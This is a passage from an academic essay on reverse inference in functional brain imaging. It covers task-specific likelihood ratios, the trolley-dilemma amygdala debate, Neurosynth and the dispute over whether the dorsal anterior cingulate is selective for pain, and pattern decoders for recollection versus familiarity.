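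Narrowing the tasks also leaves fewer data. The false-alarm rate of 0.10 comes from four activations in 40 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.23. Even if the likelihood of 0.8 is right, the ratio could plausibly be from 3.5 to 20. Suppose that participants answered aloud in half of the 40 tasks and pressed a button in the other half, and that all four false alarms occurred in the spoken half. A researcher who counts only the spoken tasks gets a false-alarm rate of 0.2 and, with the same likelihood, a ratio of 4, while one who counts only the button-press tasks has no false alarms and can't calculate a finite ratio.

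### When researchers have data on the same task

Poldrack reviewed an earlier version of the paper and replied in January 2013, after it had appeared online. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), he accepts the analysis and says it shows how reverse inference can be useful within a limited domain. But he objects to Hutzler that "in the wild reverse inference is rarely used within the same task". Researchers mostly turn to it when they don't know what to expect, and then they seldom have data from very similar tasks. He thinks Hutzler's title oversells the result. He also complains that reviewers had started to use the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which he says he would never use.

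Poldrack adds that he and Wagner had made the same point about the left prefrontal cortex in 2004. They reviewed studies in which processing the sounds of words and processing their meanings consistently went with activity in different parts of the prefrontal cortex. Someone who knows that a task involves one or the other can use the location of the activity to tell which. In an arbitrary task, the same location would be weaker evidence that a person is processing meaning, since they might not be processing language at all.

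The formula is still correct under this objection, but researchers can supply the probabilities it requires in far fewer cases. For Lindstrom's iPhone study, it requires how often the insula is active in people who hear their phone ring and don't love the phone. Nobody had measured that, and measuring it would require a way to identify those people without the scan.

A more careful study shows how easily researchers can appeal to the task without having the probabilities. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) scanned 25 physicists as they judged whether 128 statements were scientifically correct. Half of the statements were "incongruent", meaning that a common naive idea about nature leads to the wrong answer. The other half were congruent statements about the same concepts, where the naive idea gives the right answer.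 The physicists judged 81% of the incongruent physics statements correctly, compared with 96% of the congruent ones, and took about 640 milliseconds longer on the incongruent ones. Parts of their inferior and middle frontal gyri were also more active for the incongruent physics statements. Since earlier studies had linked these regions to inhibitory control, the researchers suggested that even physicists have to suppress naive ideas.

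Allaire-Duquette and colleagues defend this reverse inference by arguing that its reliability depends on the design of the task, and that "conditioning by task as we do here" increases its predictive power. They compared two kinds of statement, matched for topic and length, which rules out some other explanations for the activation, such as reading and pressing a button. But the comparison provides neither of the probabilities of activation in the formula. To get a false-alarm rate, we would need to know how often these frontal regions are more active for incongruent statements when participants aren't suppressing anything. That rate might be high, because the incongruent statements were harder and because researchers also associate the middle frontal gyrus with working memory and with switching between tasks. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues note these other associations and recommend considerable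 caution.

Hutzler's formula is therefore most defensible for a standard task that many laboratories have run, repeated with a new group of participants or new materials. In an unfamiliar task, knowledge of the task can still rule out some rival hypotheses, but it usually doesn't provide a number. Del Pinal and Nathan use knowledge of the task in this way.

### The amygdala in the trolley dilemmas

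Del Pinal and Nathan apply the idea to Greene's trolley dilemmas, which they call switch (diverting the trolley) and footbridge (throwing a person into its path). They report that one of the regions Greene's group found more active for footbridge-like dilemmas was the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that researchers have long associated with fear.

The neuroscientist Elizabeth Phelps had pointed out that the amygdala is involved in many other processes. Her examples include perceiving how strong an odor is, responding to sexually arousing stimuli, judging from a face whether to trust someone, looking at faces of other races, and perceiving biological motion and sharp contours. She argued that amygdala activation could therefore indicate any of these processes.

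Del Pinal and Nathan reply that the footbridge and switch dilemmas don't differ in odors, faces, sexual content or sharp contours. These may activate the amygdala in other tasks, but they can't easily explain why it is more active for one dilemma than for the other. Biological motion is slightly harder to rule out, since people who imagine pushing a man may picture his body moving. Still, most of Phelps's list seems irrelevant to this comparison, and using it to estimate the false-alarm rate would give too high a figure.

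The more serious rivals are processes that probably do differ between the dilemmas. Del Pinal and Nathan mention a hypothesis from 2012 that the main function of the amygdala is to process novel or emotionally salient stimuli, and not fear in particular. They think the two dilemmas are about equally novel to most people, but the philosopher John Bickle suggested to them that this might be wrong. People often face choices in which some must lose so that others gain, but they are rarely asked to use another person's body as a tool. The footbridge dilemma might then activate the amygdala because it is novel.

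They give two answers. The first is that novelty depends mainly on the particular details of a stimulus, especially perceptual ones, and that being asked to flip a switch to save people from a trolley is as unfamiliar in its details as being asked to throw someone off a bridge. They offer no measurements for this, and it isn't clear why an unusual idea couldn't count as novel. The second, better answer is that once the task has narrowed the rival explanations to one or two, experimenters can control for those directly, for instance by varying how novel the dilemmas of each type are. If the amygdala still responds more to footbridge-like dilemmas when the two types are equally novel, novelty can't be the whole explanation.

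Even so, emotional salience remains a possible explanation for the activation. Throwing a man to his death is surely more gripping than pulling a lever, even for someone whose judgment comes from a moral rule. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 primer on another method of measuring brain activity, lists learning, surprise and attention among the processes that activate the amygdala. A dilemma that surprises people or holds their attention might therefore activate it without any fear or distress. Del Pinal and Nathan have shown that the false-alarm rate for this comparison is lower than Phelps's list suggests, but it may still be high. They concede that nobody can meaningfully calculate the exact probability of fear given this activation, and they make the strength of the argument depend on what later research finds about how selective these regions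 are. Large databases of published studies later made a rough test of Greene's inference possible.

### Two tasks in one formula

Del Pinal and Nathan agree with Hutzler that the task is important but doubt that his formula can represent the evidence from these dilemmas. The evidence is that the amygdala was active in the footbridge task and not in the switch task. If we add these findings to the formula as separate conditions, the conditions include both tasks, ACT and not-ACT. ACT and not-ACT contradict each other, and a probability conditional on a contradiction is undefined.

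They propose to treat each task and its result as a pair. If t1 is the footbridge task and t2 is the switch task, the quantity to calculate is:

P(COG | <t1, ACT> & <t2, not-ACT>)

The pairs are compatible, because the region can be active in one task and inactive in another. They also show why a second task is useful. Suppose a region is active 80% of the time when people feel distress, 80% of the time when they encounter something novel, and 10% of the time otherwise. One hypothesis is that only the footbridge dilemma causes distress and neither dilemma is novel. The rival is that both are equally novel and neither causes distress. Activation in the footbridge task has a probability of 0.8 on each hypothesis, so that task alone can't separate them. If responses in the two tasks are independent, the probability of activation in the footbridge task and none in the switch task is 0.8 × 0.9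 = 0.72 on the distress hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the novelty hypothesis, a ratio of 4.5. If Bickle is right and only the footbridge dilemma is novel, both probabilities are 0.72, so the ratio is 1 and the second task doesn't help separate the hypotheses.

But Hutzler's formula can produce the same numbers. The contradiction arises only if ACT means "the region is active" regardless of the task. If ACT1 means that the region is active during the footbridge task, and ACT2 that it is active during the switch task, we only have to replace ACT in the formula with "ACT1 and not-ACT2" and let TASK stand for an experiment that contains both dilemmas. The pairs are a useful reminder to record which activation belongs to which task, but they don't require a different theory of reverse inference.

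The hypothesis must also be restricted to the task, which the pairs don't do. Del Pinal and Nathan state COG only as the hypothesis that processes involving negative emotion are engaged. They need the hypothesis that these processes are engaged in the footbridge task, or more strongly there than in the switch task.

An even simpler option is to let ACT mean that the region is more active for footbridge than for switch. This fits the usual definition of activation as a difference between two conditions, and it avoids a statistical problem with pairs. A region that responds almost identically to both tasks may barely pass the activation threshold in one and barely miss it in the other. The pair notation would record that as ACT and not-ACT, whereas a direct comparison would show almost no difference.

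### Choosing the reference tasks

An anonymous reviewer asked Del Pinal and Nathan what happens if the supporters of two theories disagree about which tasks are relevant. They answer that some disagreement about what a region does is inevitable, so experimenters should consider a wide range of plausible processes and design control tasks to test which are involved.

Del Pinal and Nathan give an example of how not to do this, a 2007 study in which Marco Iacoboni and colleagues showed swing voters videos of US presidential candidates. The voters' amygdala was more active when they watched Mitt Romney than when they watched the other candidates, and the researchers took this as a sign of anxiety or a similar emotion. Del Pinal and Nathan point out that Romney might have been less well known than the others, or more attractive. Showing videos of handsome people, some famous and some unknown,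 would have helped to separate these explanations.

Control tasks help with rival explanations that someone has thought of, but researchers must still choose which earlier experiments should supply the probabilities. For a study of silent reading, the reference tasks might be all language tasks, all tasks with printed words, or only silent reading, and each choice could give a different ratio. Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that the field needs to work more on distinguishing and classifying tasks, and considers this more important than classifying mental processes. Without an agreed classification, researchers who have seen the results can choose the tasks that favor their preferred conclusion, just as they can choose a convenient rival explanation. In both cases, the remedy is to make the choice before collecting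 the data.

Repeated tasks also affect broad and narrow sets of experiments differently. Del Pinal and Nathan object to Poldrack's BrainMap calculation because nobody knows how many of its 3,222 comparisons use the same task or a very similar one. If half of the non-language comparisons came from a single popular memory task, the false-alarm rate would mostly describe that task. But repetitions of one task are useful for Hutzler's purposes, because they show how often the region is active during it.

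There is also a philosophical argument for narrow sets. Klein argues that we should attribute functions to brain regions in a context-sensitive way. Some researchers hope to find one abstract description of everything a region does, but he doubts that such descriptions would interest psychologists. If a region contributes different things in different contexts, a false-alarm rate over all tasks averages several relationships and may not resemble any of them. (The apparent function of a neuron in an artificial network can likewise depend on which inputs researchers show it.) Klein is still critical of Greene's inference. Someone can accept that a region's function depends on context and still think that we know too little about what the amygdala does in this particular context.

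*Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) warns about narrow sets of tasks because conclusions about mental processes from a single study risk "merely capturing this task". In the invented example, the lexical word tasks might also have been harder than the letter-counting tasks. If every lexical task was hard and every other word task was easy, activation would favor a hard task over an easy one by the same factor of 8. To distinguish lexical processing from difficulty, we would need hard tasks that are not lexical, and these might not involve words at all.

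Whether the region tracks lexical access or difficulty may not matter for a predictive reverse inference about another word task of the same kind, as long as the two keep occurring together. But it matters a great deal for a functional reverse inference, because a region that responds to difficulty doesn't have the function of looking up words. So narrowing the range of tasks can make activation a better sign of a process while giving us less reason to think that the region carries it out.

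### Whether the reasoning is circular

Guy Van Orden and Kenneth Paap argued in 1997 that inferences from imaging are circular. As Del Pinal and Nathan present the objection, researchers first assume that a task involves some process, and use that assumption to link the process to a brain region. They then observe activity in the same region during a similar task and conclude that this task involves the process too. The brain data support the conclusion, but the researchers had already more or less assumed it.

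Del Pinal and Nathan answer that good reverse inferences test for a component, such as distress, that researchers can study separately, rather than testing a whole theory of, say, moral judgment. An experimenter can link distress or fear to a brain region by showing people frightening or disgusting things without any moral dilemma, and can link rule-following to a region by using rules that have nothing to do with morality. Del Pinal and Nathan say these tasks are simple enough that we can safely assume which process takes place. If the same region is later active during a moral dilemma, that is new information.

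This seems to answer the charge of circularity, but it is in tension with the rest of the section's defense of task-specific probabilities. The reply takes the link between process and region from tasks unlike the one under study, whereas Hutzler's formula needs the probability of activation given the process in the task under study. Fear of a frightening picture might activate the amygdala 70% of the time, and distress at reading about the footbridge dilemma far less often. Using the figure from the picture task avoids circularity but assumes that the same figure holds for the dilemmas. A figure from the dilemmas themselves would be the right one, but someone would first have to establish which dilemmas cause distress.

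The same difficulty affects the invented word tasks. The count of 4 in 40 depends on the assumption that people don't look up a word in the lexicon when they count its letters. But skilled readers often recognize words without trying to, so some of the four activations may have been correct detections. The ratio of 8 is reliable only if the tasks are labeled correctly. Roskies (2025) argues in *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* that forward inference is more problematic than neuroscientists have recognized, and that critics have been too hard on reverse inference. If the labels are wrong, the error begins in forward inference and carries over into reverse inference.

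Researchers can sometimes use behavior to label tasks independently of the brain scans. People usually recognize common words faster than rare ones, so a difference in response times between the two is evidence that a task involves the lexicon. Researchers could sort word tasks by this evidence and then count how often the region is active in each group. This would give them a ratio specific to word tasks without assuming the conclusion it is meant to support. The ratio would be most useful for studying people who are reading silently, since they give no responses to time, but we would have to assume that the region behaves the same way when nobody has to respond.

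## Estimating the probabilities from thousands of published studies

Poldrack's ratio for Broca's area came from 749 papers that experts had sorted under broad headings. In 2011, Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and three colleagues introduced Neurosynth, an online database that sorts papers automatically and so can cover far more of the literature. It held 507,891 activations from 14,371 studies by December 2022, according to *Heart failure decouples the precuneus in interaction with social cognition*. Anyone can choose a point in the brain and see which words tend to appear in papers that report activation there. Neurosynth looks like the obvious way to strengthen reverse inference if the inference is weak because nobody knows the false-alarm rates.

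### How Neurosynth turns words into probabilities

For each article, the software records the terms that appear often and the coordinates of the activations. To make a map for a term such as "pain", it then takes these steps:

1. It divides the studies into those that use the term and those that don't.
2. For each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue, the unit in which fMRI records its signal), it finds the share of studies in each group that report activation at or near that point. These shares are P(ACT | TERM) and P(ACT | no TERM).
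3. It tests whether the two shares differ, and expresses the result as a z-score. The less probable such a difference would be if the term and the activation were unrelated, the higher the score.
4. It can also use Bayes' theorem to calculate P(TERM | ACT), the probability that a study uses the term given that it reports activation there.

The last step requires a prior, which the developers set to 0.5 for every term. With that prior, as in Poldrack's calculation, the posterior is only another form of the likelihood ratio against the catch-all. A posterior of 0.82 for "pain" means that studies using the word are 4.6 times as likely to report activation at that voxel as studies that don't use it, not that 82% of the studies with activation there mention pain.

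A term is also only a stand-in for a mental process. Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, interprets a posterior of 80% strictly. If exactly half of all imaging papers had "pain" in their abstracts, activation at this voxel would raise the probability of finding the word from 50% to 80%. But a paper on empathy may use the word often although nobody in the scanner was hurt, and a paper on chronic pain may report scans of patients taken during a memory test. *Gene Expression Correlates of the Cortical Network Underlying Sentence Processing* explains that the software attaches a frequent term to every coordinate in the paper, so in a study of pain and memory the memory activations count toward pain too. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* points out that the software also doesn't distinguish increases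 in activity from decreases.

Yarkoni still thinks that terms are usually decent proxies, as long as the claims are loose. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* provides some support for this, reporting that Neurosynth's maps agree reasonably well with ones that researchers assembled by hand. Random labeling errors would mostly pull the ratios toward 1. Systematic errors would do more harm, for instance if one group of researchers used a word in its own sense.

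### The claim that a region is selective for pain

The best-known dispute about Neurosynth concerns the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Researchers have linked it to pain, conflict between responses, executive control and salience (roughly, whether something stands out). Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used Neurosynth to find out which account fits best. They had a stake in the answer, because in 2003 they had used reverse inference to conclude, from activation in what they took to be the dACC, that social exclusion shares mechanisms with physical pain.

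Lieberman and Eisenberger began with 10,903 studies and 21 terms in four groups: pain, executive control, conflict and salience. The forward inference maps, which show where studies using a term tend to report activation, showed some activation in the dACC for every term. Among the reverse inference maps, only those for "pain", "painful" and "noxious" covered much of the region. They then took one term from each group and checked its z-score at eight evenly spaced points along the midline of the dACC.

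| Term | Studies using it | Points out of eight with a z-score of at least 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 410 | 7 |
| Executive | 531 | 0 |
| Conflict | 246 | 1 |
| Salience | 222 | 0 |

At each of the seven points, the z-score for "pain" was significantly higher than the z-scores for the other three terms. Lieberman and Eisenberger also looked at every psychological term in the database, and "pain" had the highest z-score at six of the eight points. "Clinically" had the highest at one of the remaining two points, and "chronic pain" at the other. They concluded that the dACC is selective for pain, and that pain is the only one of these processes that researchers can reliably infer from its activation.

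Yarkoni answered in two long blog posts. Wager, Atlas and eight co-authors, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, added a short letter, *Pain in the ACC?*, in 2016.

Part of the argument was about where the dACC is. Lieberman and Eisenberger observed that the forward inference map for the term "dACC" peaks in the neighboring supplementary motor area (SMA), and suggested that researchers often confuse the two. Yarkoni admitted that he had made this mistake in the 2011 paper. But he found that the reverse inference map for "dACC" is in the right place, so the field as a whole isn't confused. He also looked up the location from the 2003 study of social exclusion. The top terms there were "SMA" and "motor", and "pain" had no significant association with it. So even if the dACC were perfectly selective for pain, that would not support the original inference from exclusion to pain.

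### Which rivals to include

Yarkoni found it puzzling that the main analysis compared pain with only three other groups when, by his count, Neurosynth had more than 3,000 terms in 2015. The analysis left out fear, reward and autonomic control (regulation of functions such as heart rate and sweating), all of which other researchers had linked to the dACC. Neurosynth's maps for these terms also show significant associations there.

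Lieberman and Eisenberger replied in a post on Lieberman's blog, and *Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015) quotes that post at length. They said they had used "selective" in a weak sense, to mean that pain activates the dACC more reliably than "the other terms of interest" do. Yarkoni objected that this would allow researchers to call a region selective for almost anything. Someone who favors fear could compare it with sustained attention and salience, decide that pain isn't of interest, and publish a paper claiming that the dACC is selective for fear. Researchers have the same freedom when they choose which alternative to use in a likelihood ratio, but the word "selective" suggests they have already ruled out the rest. Yarkoni would use the word only if the region has a negligible association with all the readily available alternatives, and the researchers have included the main ones.

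Lieberman and Eisenberger left out fear because they think the dACC acts as an alarm that responds to several kinds of distress, and that fear and autonomic responses belong to the same family of explanations as pain. Yarkoni answers that a region with such a general function isn't selective for pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger's reasoning would also let a paper on fear move its pain results to the supplement, because painful things are frightening.

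Wager and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a one- or two-word description of what the dACC does. They estimate that it has about 550 million neurons, and they cite recordings in which some neurons respond to attention, movement or expected reward and only a small minority respond to pain. A broader description could still be right. One proposal is "adaptive control", which means choosing how to respond to physical harm or to abstract errors, but Yuan Yao and colleagues call the evidence for it limited in a conference abstract in *Book of Posters*.

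Yarkoni also compared pain with individual rivals, which is close to what Machery recommends. For each pair of terms, he kept only the studies that used one and not the other, and tested in which group dACC activation was more common. It was more common for pain than for emotion or touch. Pain did not differ reliably from fear, autonomic control or salience, even though salience had done very badly in the original analysis. These tests use only a few hundred studies, so they could easily miss a real difference. But the burden of proof was on Lieberman and Eisenberger, who claimed that pain stands out, and they had not shown that it does against these three rivals.

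### Strength of evidence and size of effect

Lieberman and Eisenberger compared z-scores, which combine the size of a difference with the amount of data behind it. Suppose a region is active in 15% of the studies that use a certain term and in 5% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. In a database of 10,900 studies, the z-score is about 8.7 if 400 studies use the term and about 2.9 if 40 do. Activation is equally good evidence in both cases, but the second z-score would miss the threshold of 3.1. Yarkoni compares the mistake to declaring a drug the only effective treatment for depression because a trial with 3,000 patients produced a smaller p-value than a psychotherapy trial with 100.

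Lieberman and Eisenberger had preferred z-scores because of a reasonable worry that small samples can inflate the posteriors. When Yarkoni ranked terms by their posteriors instead, the top terms at one point in the dACC were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At another they were "dysregulation", "heat" and "happy faces". It's more likely that few studies use the phrase "happy faces" than that this part of the dACC mainly processes them. Yarkoni agrees that estimates for rare terms are unstable, but he would withhold judgment until there are more data.

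For the four main terms, the objection seems to matter less than he suggests. More studies use "executive" than "pain", so a larger sample can't explain why "pain" has higher z-scores than "executive". It could explain part of the gap between "pain" and the two rarer terms, "conflict" and "salience", but Lieberman and Eisenberger report that their graphs look much the same with posteriors as with z-scores. The objection is stronger against the ranking across the whole database, where "pain" is compared with many terms that have far fewer studies.

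### Which prior to use

About 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth use the term "pain" and about 16% use "memory". A uniform prior leaves this difference out of the posteriors. The table shows how the posteriors change when the difference is included.

| Posterior with a prior of 0.5 | Likelihood ratio | Posterior with pain's base rate, 3.5% | Posterior with memory's base rate, 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
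| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0.82 | 4.6 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Suppose a voxel has a posterior of 0.82 for pain and 0.60 for memory under a uniform prior. With base rates as priors, a study that activates it is more likely to mention memory (22%) than pain (14%). Yarkoni also used base rates as priors in the real data, and found that most voxels in the dACC had a posterior of no more than 10% for "pain". The posterior for "motor", which 18% of studies use, was substantially higher throughout the region, although its z-scores were lower in most of it.

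Wager and colleagues checked this without relying on the software's terms. For one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selective for pain, they identified 647 studies in the database that reported activation within 8 mm. They read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and assigned each a topic. Pain was the topic of 12%, and half were about some form of cognition. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* lists their other figures as 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language. Someone who concluded from activation at this point that a study was about pain would usually be wrong.

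Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) called for "hit rate-adjusted effects and posterior probabilities with fair priors" in the subtitle of their letter, *Reply to Wager et al*. The original paper had already defended the uniform prior as a way to stop common terms from overwhelming rare ones. There is a good argument for this adjustment, which the critics' own numbers can illustrate. Pain accounts for 12% of the studies that report activation at this point but only about 3.5% of the database, so it is more than three times as common as expected by chance. Memory also accounts for 12% of those studies, but for 16% of the database, so it is slightly less common than expected by chance. The comparison is rough because the base rates count words, while the 12% figures count topics that people assigned by hand. Activation at this point is therefore evidence for pain and, if anything, slight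 evidence against memory, even though the two end up equally probable.

The uniform prior can't describe the literature, because if each of 3,000 terms had a probability of 0.5, the average abstract would use 1,500 of them. But Neurosynth's base rates aren't the right prior either, because they reflect what scientists choose to study. Yarkoni makes this point himself and suggests that pain could be ten times as common in life as in the database. A prior of 35% and a likelihood ratio of 4.6 would give a posterior of 71%. In an experiment where participants only look at pictures, he might set the prior at 1%, and the same activation would raise it to about 4%. He concludes that reverse inference is impossible without a prior, and that the prior will usually affect the answer more than the brain data do.

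A likelihoodist would reply that what the database can contribute is the ratio, which is 4.6 in all of these cases. This is a fair defense of the uniform-prior maps, but not of how Lieberman and Eisenberger used them. They wrote that pain "can be reliably inferred" from activity in the dACC, although they warned in the same paper that a posterior of 0.82 is not an 82% chance. Reliable inference requires a high posterior, and they hadn't calculated the posterior with any realistic prior.

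Lieberman and Eisenberger established that activation in much of the dACC favors pain over not-pain, and that the association is stronger than for the three other terms they tested. Yarkoni accepts that parts of the region respond preferentially in studies of pain. But critics established that other processes are also associated with the region and that its activation alone doesn't make pain probable. These findings are enough to reject the claim that the dACC is selective for pain, and with it the functional conclusion that it is a pain region.

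### Problems that more studies won't solve

Yarkoni's most troubling objection is that the likelihoods themselves may be biased, because experiments induce some mental states more strongly than others. Experimenters can cause intense pain in a scanner with a device attached to someone's arm, but they usually study fear or disgust by showing pictures, which most people find rather mild. If the dACC responded to pain and emotion in exactly the same way, it would still be active in more of the pain studies because the pain was stronger. Yarkoni thinks this is probably happening, because comparisons between pain and almost any other term show large parts of the brain more active for pain and very few parts less active. Changing the prior doesn't correct this bias, and more studies with the same devices and pictures would make the estimated likelihood ratio more precise without removing the bias.

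Expectations can also distort the likelihoods. Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge that researchers who expect a region to be active are more likely to report that it is, so an established belief about the dACC can help produce the evidence that supports it. Yarkoni considers this worry legitimate but overstated.

The studies are also not independent. Del Pinal and Nathan's complaint about repeated tasks in BrainMap applies to Neurosynth too, and the repetition makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If every task had been used in ten studies, and whether a region was active had a correlation of 0.2 between studies with the same task, the variance of an estimated activation rate would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be with independent studies. The 410 pain studies would then provide as much information as about 146 independent ones, and z-scores would shrink by the square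 root of 2.8. The highest z-score for pain in the dACC would fall from 11.98 to about 7.2, still far above the threshold, but weaker associations, with z-scores of 4 or 5, would drop below it.

Worse, the repeated tasks may not represent the process. If most studies of pain used short bursts of heat on the arm, the likelihood for "pain" would mainly describe the brain's response to sudden heat and the urge to pull away. It might be quite wrong for a headache. The estimate would be useful in another heat experiment, consistent with Hutzler's proposal, but it would appear in the database as the likelihood for pain in general.

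### Testing the moral-judgment inference

Díaz (2019), in *Using fMRI in experimental philosophy*, used Neurosynth to test two forms of reverse inference on Greene's moral dilemmas. Greene's group called dilemmas like footbridge "personal" and dilemmas like switch "impersonal". In March 2018, Díaz looked up the brain locations that the group had reported as more active for personal dilemmas. Only one, in the medial frontal lobe (Brodmann areas 9 and 10), was consistently associated with "emotion".

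Díaz started with the probabilistic form, which estimates how probable emotion is given the activation. With Neurosynth's uniform prior, the posterior for "emotional" at this location was 0.71. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.4, hardly more than the 2.26 Poldrack found for language in Broca's area with a far smaller database. Many other terms had higher posteriors, including "mentalizing" (thinking about other people's mental states) at 0.85, "moral" at 0.82 and "autobiographical" at 0.80. Díaz concluded that activation there can't strongly support the emotional account.

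The probabilities alone overstate the importance of some of these rivals. Both kinds of dilemma are moral, so "moral" can't easily explain why the area responds more to one kind. Mentalizing is harder to dismiss, since a person about to push a man off a bridge may well think about what the man is thinking. Neurosynth's probabilities cover every kind of task, so they don't measure how often mentalizing alone would produce this difference between dilemmas.

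The comparative form did better at first. If the only alternative is that people apply an abstract moral rule, the activation just has to favor emotion over rule-following. Díaz allowed that it did, because the term "rule" had no consistent association with the area. But people can apply a rule and feel upset at the same time, so the rival account can include the same process. He argued that the data would count against the rule account only if they showed that people were not following a rule in personal dilemmas. Greene's group had found less activation in some other areas during these dilemmas, which could be a sign of less rule-following, but Díaz found no consistent association between "rule" and those areas either. He concluded that the data gave no reason to prefer the emotional account, and that experimental philosophers should not use fMRI to test such hypotheses.

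This second result is weaker than it looks, because z-scores depend on the number of studies as well as the effect size. Díaz found 790 studies associated with "emotion" and only 141 with "rule". An equally strong association would produce a much lower z-score for "rule", so its absence from the results may mean only that there were too few studies. "Rule" is also a poor label for following moral rules, since a paper might use the word for a rule for sorting cards. So his searches show that Neurosynth provides little evidence about moral rules, not that brain data couldn't distinguish rule-following from emotion if someone had the right studies. His objection about compatible processes is stronger, since it doesn't depend on the database.

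### Association tests and later tools

Neurosynth has since renamed its reverse inference maps "association test" maps, and Yarkoni's second post suggests why the new name is better. The maps on the website show z-scores, which don't depend on the choice of prior. The z-scores indicate how confident a researcher can be that a term and an activation are related at all, whereas a reverse inference estimates how probable a process is given the activation. The website never showed posterior maps, because Yarkoni thought people would misread them.

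Researchers have continued to use Neurosynth to interpret brain activity. *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics* describes Neurosynth's image decoder, which takes a map of the whole brain and returns a list of related terms. *Neurofunctional Correlates of Emotional Dysregulation* used Neurosynth in this way to support the interpretation of its results, by finding the terms whose maps correlated most strongly with them. Like a z-score, a correlation between two maps is not a posterior probability, and the terms are still words from papers.

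A newer platform, *Neurosynth Compose*, lets researchers select the studies for a meta-analysis themselves. Traditional reviews of this kind can take hundreds of hours, and the platform is meant to reduce the work and make the selections reusable. Careful selection could remove papers that only mention a process and stop one popular task from dominating the estimate. But the researchers would again have to decide which tasks count as examples of pain or rule-following, and two groups with different theories could decide differently and get different ratios.

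## Using patterns of activity instead of single regions

Neurosynth records where studies found activation, so it can't separate two processes that activate the same place, even if their patterns of activity there differ. Suppose a region contains two voxels. Recollecting an event raises activity in the first by 3 units and in the second by 1, while a feeling of familiarity raises the first by 1 and the second by 3. The region's average rises by 2 units either way, but subtracting the second voxel's increase from the first's gives 2 for recollection and −2 for familiarity, which distinguishes them. Some defenders of reverse inference therefore take a pattern across many voxels as their evidence, and use a decoder to tell one pattern from another.

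### How researchers train and test a decoder

Weiskopf describes the usual procedure for fMRI, which goes roughly like this:

1. Participants perform two or more tasks in the scanner, and the researchers label each scan with the task or stimulus that produced it. A scan is a list of numbers, one for each voxel, and often has 10,000 to 50,000 of them.
2. The researchers divide the scans into a training set and a test set. They often hold back all the scans from one participant for the test.
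3. A learning algorithm uses the labeled training scans to find a positive or negative weight for each voxel.
4. To classify a scan, the decoder multiplies the activity x of each voxel by its weight w and adds up the results, together with a constant b. If w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + b is above zero, the scan gets one label, and if it is below zero, the other.
5. The researchers freeze the weights, apply them to the test scans and count how many labels are right.

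For the two voxels above, weights of 1 and −1 with b = 0 would work. With real data, many sets of weights separate the training scans. A common algorithm, the support vector machine, picks the set that leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest scans on either side.

The held-out scans are essential because, when there are more voxels than scans, some set of weights will almost always separate the training scans perfectly, even if the labels are random. Weights fitted to random labels do no better than chance on new scans.

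Weiskopf's main illustration is a 2005 study by Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong. They trained a decoder on activity in the visual cortex of people who were looking at stripes tilted to 45 or 135 degrees. They then showed both sets of stripes at once and asked people to attend to one of them. The decoder identified the attended set with nearly 80% accuracy, although the image was the same whichever set people attended to.

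### Linking pattern and process within one experiment

In *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2017), Del Pinal and Nathan argue that inferences from patterns overcome important objections to inferences from locations. Any reverse inference needs independent evidence that the observed activity goes with one process and not its rival. For a location, this evidence comes from other experiments, in which the same region was active during many different tasks, while for a decoder it can come from an earlier phase of the same experiment.

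In *Mapping the Mind*, Nathan and Del Pinal explain this with a study of recognition memory by Kenneth Norman and colleagues. Norman and colleagues assume that recognition can draw on recollection or familiarity, which correspond roughly to remembering and knowing in Henson's example. On one account, people rely on recollection by default and use familiarity only when they can't recollect anything. On a rival account, cues in the situation determine which one people use, and neither is the default.

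The participants first studied words such as "shoe", forming a mental image of each. In some later blocks, they had to answer "yes" only if they could recall details of the image. In others, they had to ignore any details and answer "yes" if the word was familiar. The researchers trained a decoder on some of these blocks and tested it on the rest. In a second phase, participants said whether words were old or new, and the decoder classified the scans from trials on which they correctly said "old". Participants had both kinds of information available on these trials, so the default account predicts that the decoder will label the scans as recollection. The labels were more mixed than this, and Nathan and Del Pinal take the result to support the rival account.

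In Bayes' theorem, ACT now means that the decoder gives a scan a particular label. Researchers can estimate both probabilities of ACT from the held-out blocks, so they don't need to get the false-alarm rate from a database of unrelated experiments. If the decoder labels 80% of recollection blocks and 20% of familiarity blocks as "recollection", that label has a likelihood ratio of 4. This method combines two defenses from earlier sections by comparing two named processes, as Machery recommends, and estimating the probabilities in a task close to the one of interest, as Hutzler recommends.

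The pattern can be spread across the brain, so no one has to assume that recollection takes place in a particular region. Nathan and Del Pinal need only a reliable association between the pattern and the process. They don't identify the two, because each voxel averages over thousands of neurons and leaves out the mechanism by which those neurons work.

The method also shares a limit with Machery's proposal. A decoder trained on two labels must assign one of them, so it classifies a scan as recollection or familiarity even if the participant was guessing or daydreaming. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017) note in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* that earlier decoders chose among a small set of mental states. They argue that a useful decoder must be able to interpret many states in arbitrary combinations.

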